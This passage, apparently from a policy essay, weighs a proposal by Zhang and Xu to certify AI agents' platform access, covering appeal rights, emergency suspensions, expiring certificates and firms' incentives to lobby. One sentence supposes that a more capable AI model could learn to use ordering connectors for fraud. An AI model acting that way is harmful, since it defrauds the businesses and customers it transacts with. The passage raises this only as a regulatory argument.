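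Zhang and Xu would give certified agents further protection, including notice of a problem, time to fix it and a right of appeal. These protections make sense when Amazon might cite security to shut out a competitor, but they could hinder a regulator facing a new danger. If a more capable AI model learned to use ordering connectors for fraud, every certified company could truthfully say it had met the standard, and each could appeal.

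Zhang and Xu allow emergency suspensions, as long as they are temporary and someone records the reasons. They would also update the standard as new evidence appeared. A law could go further by stating that a certificate protects its holder only against platforms and gives the holder no claim against a regulator that later bans the whole activity.

Certificates could also expire, as The Box Commons recommends. A company would then have to justify keeping its access, rather than the regulator having to justify removing it. The firm with the ordering connector would still lose $240,000 a year without renewal, so it would lobby hard. Shorter certificates would also make companies less willing to invest, including in safety. The benefits of certification in Zhang and Xu's model depend on providers being confident of keeping their access. The more they invest because of that confidence, the harder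 they will fight to keep their access.
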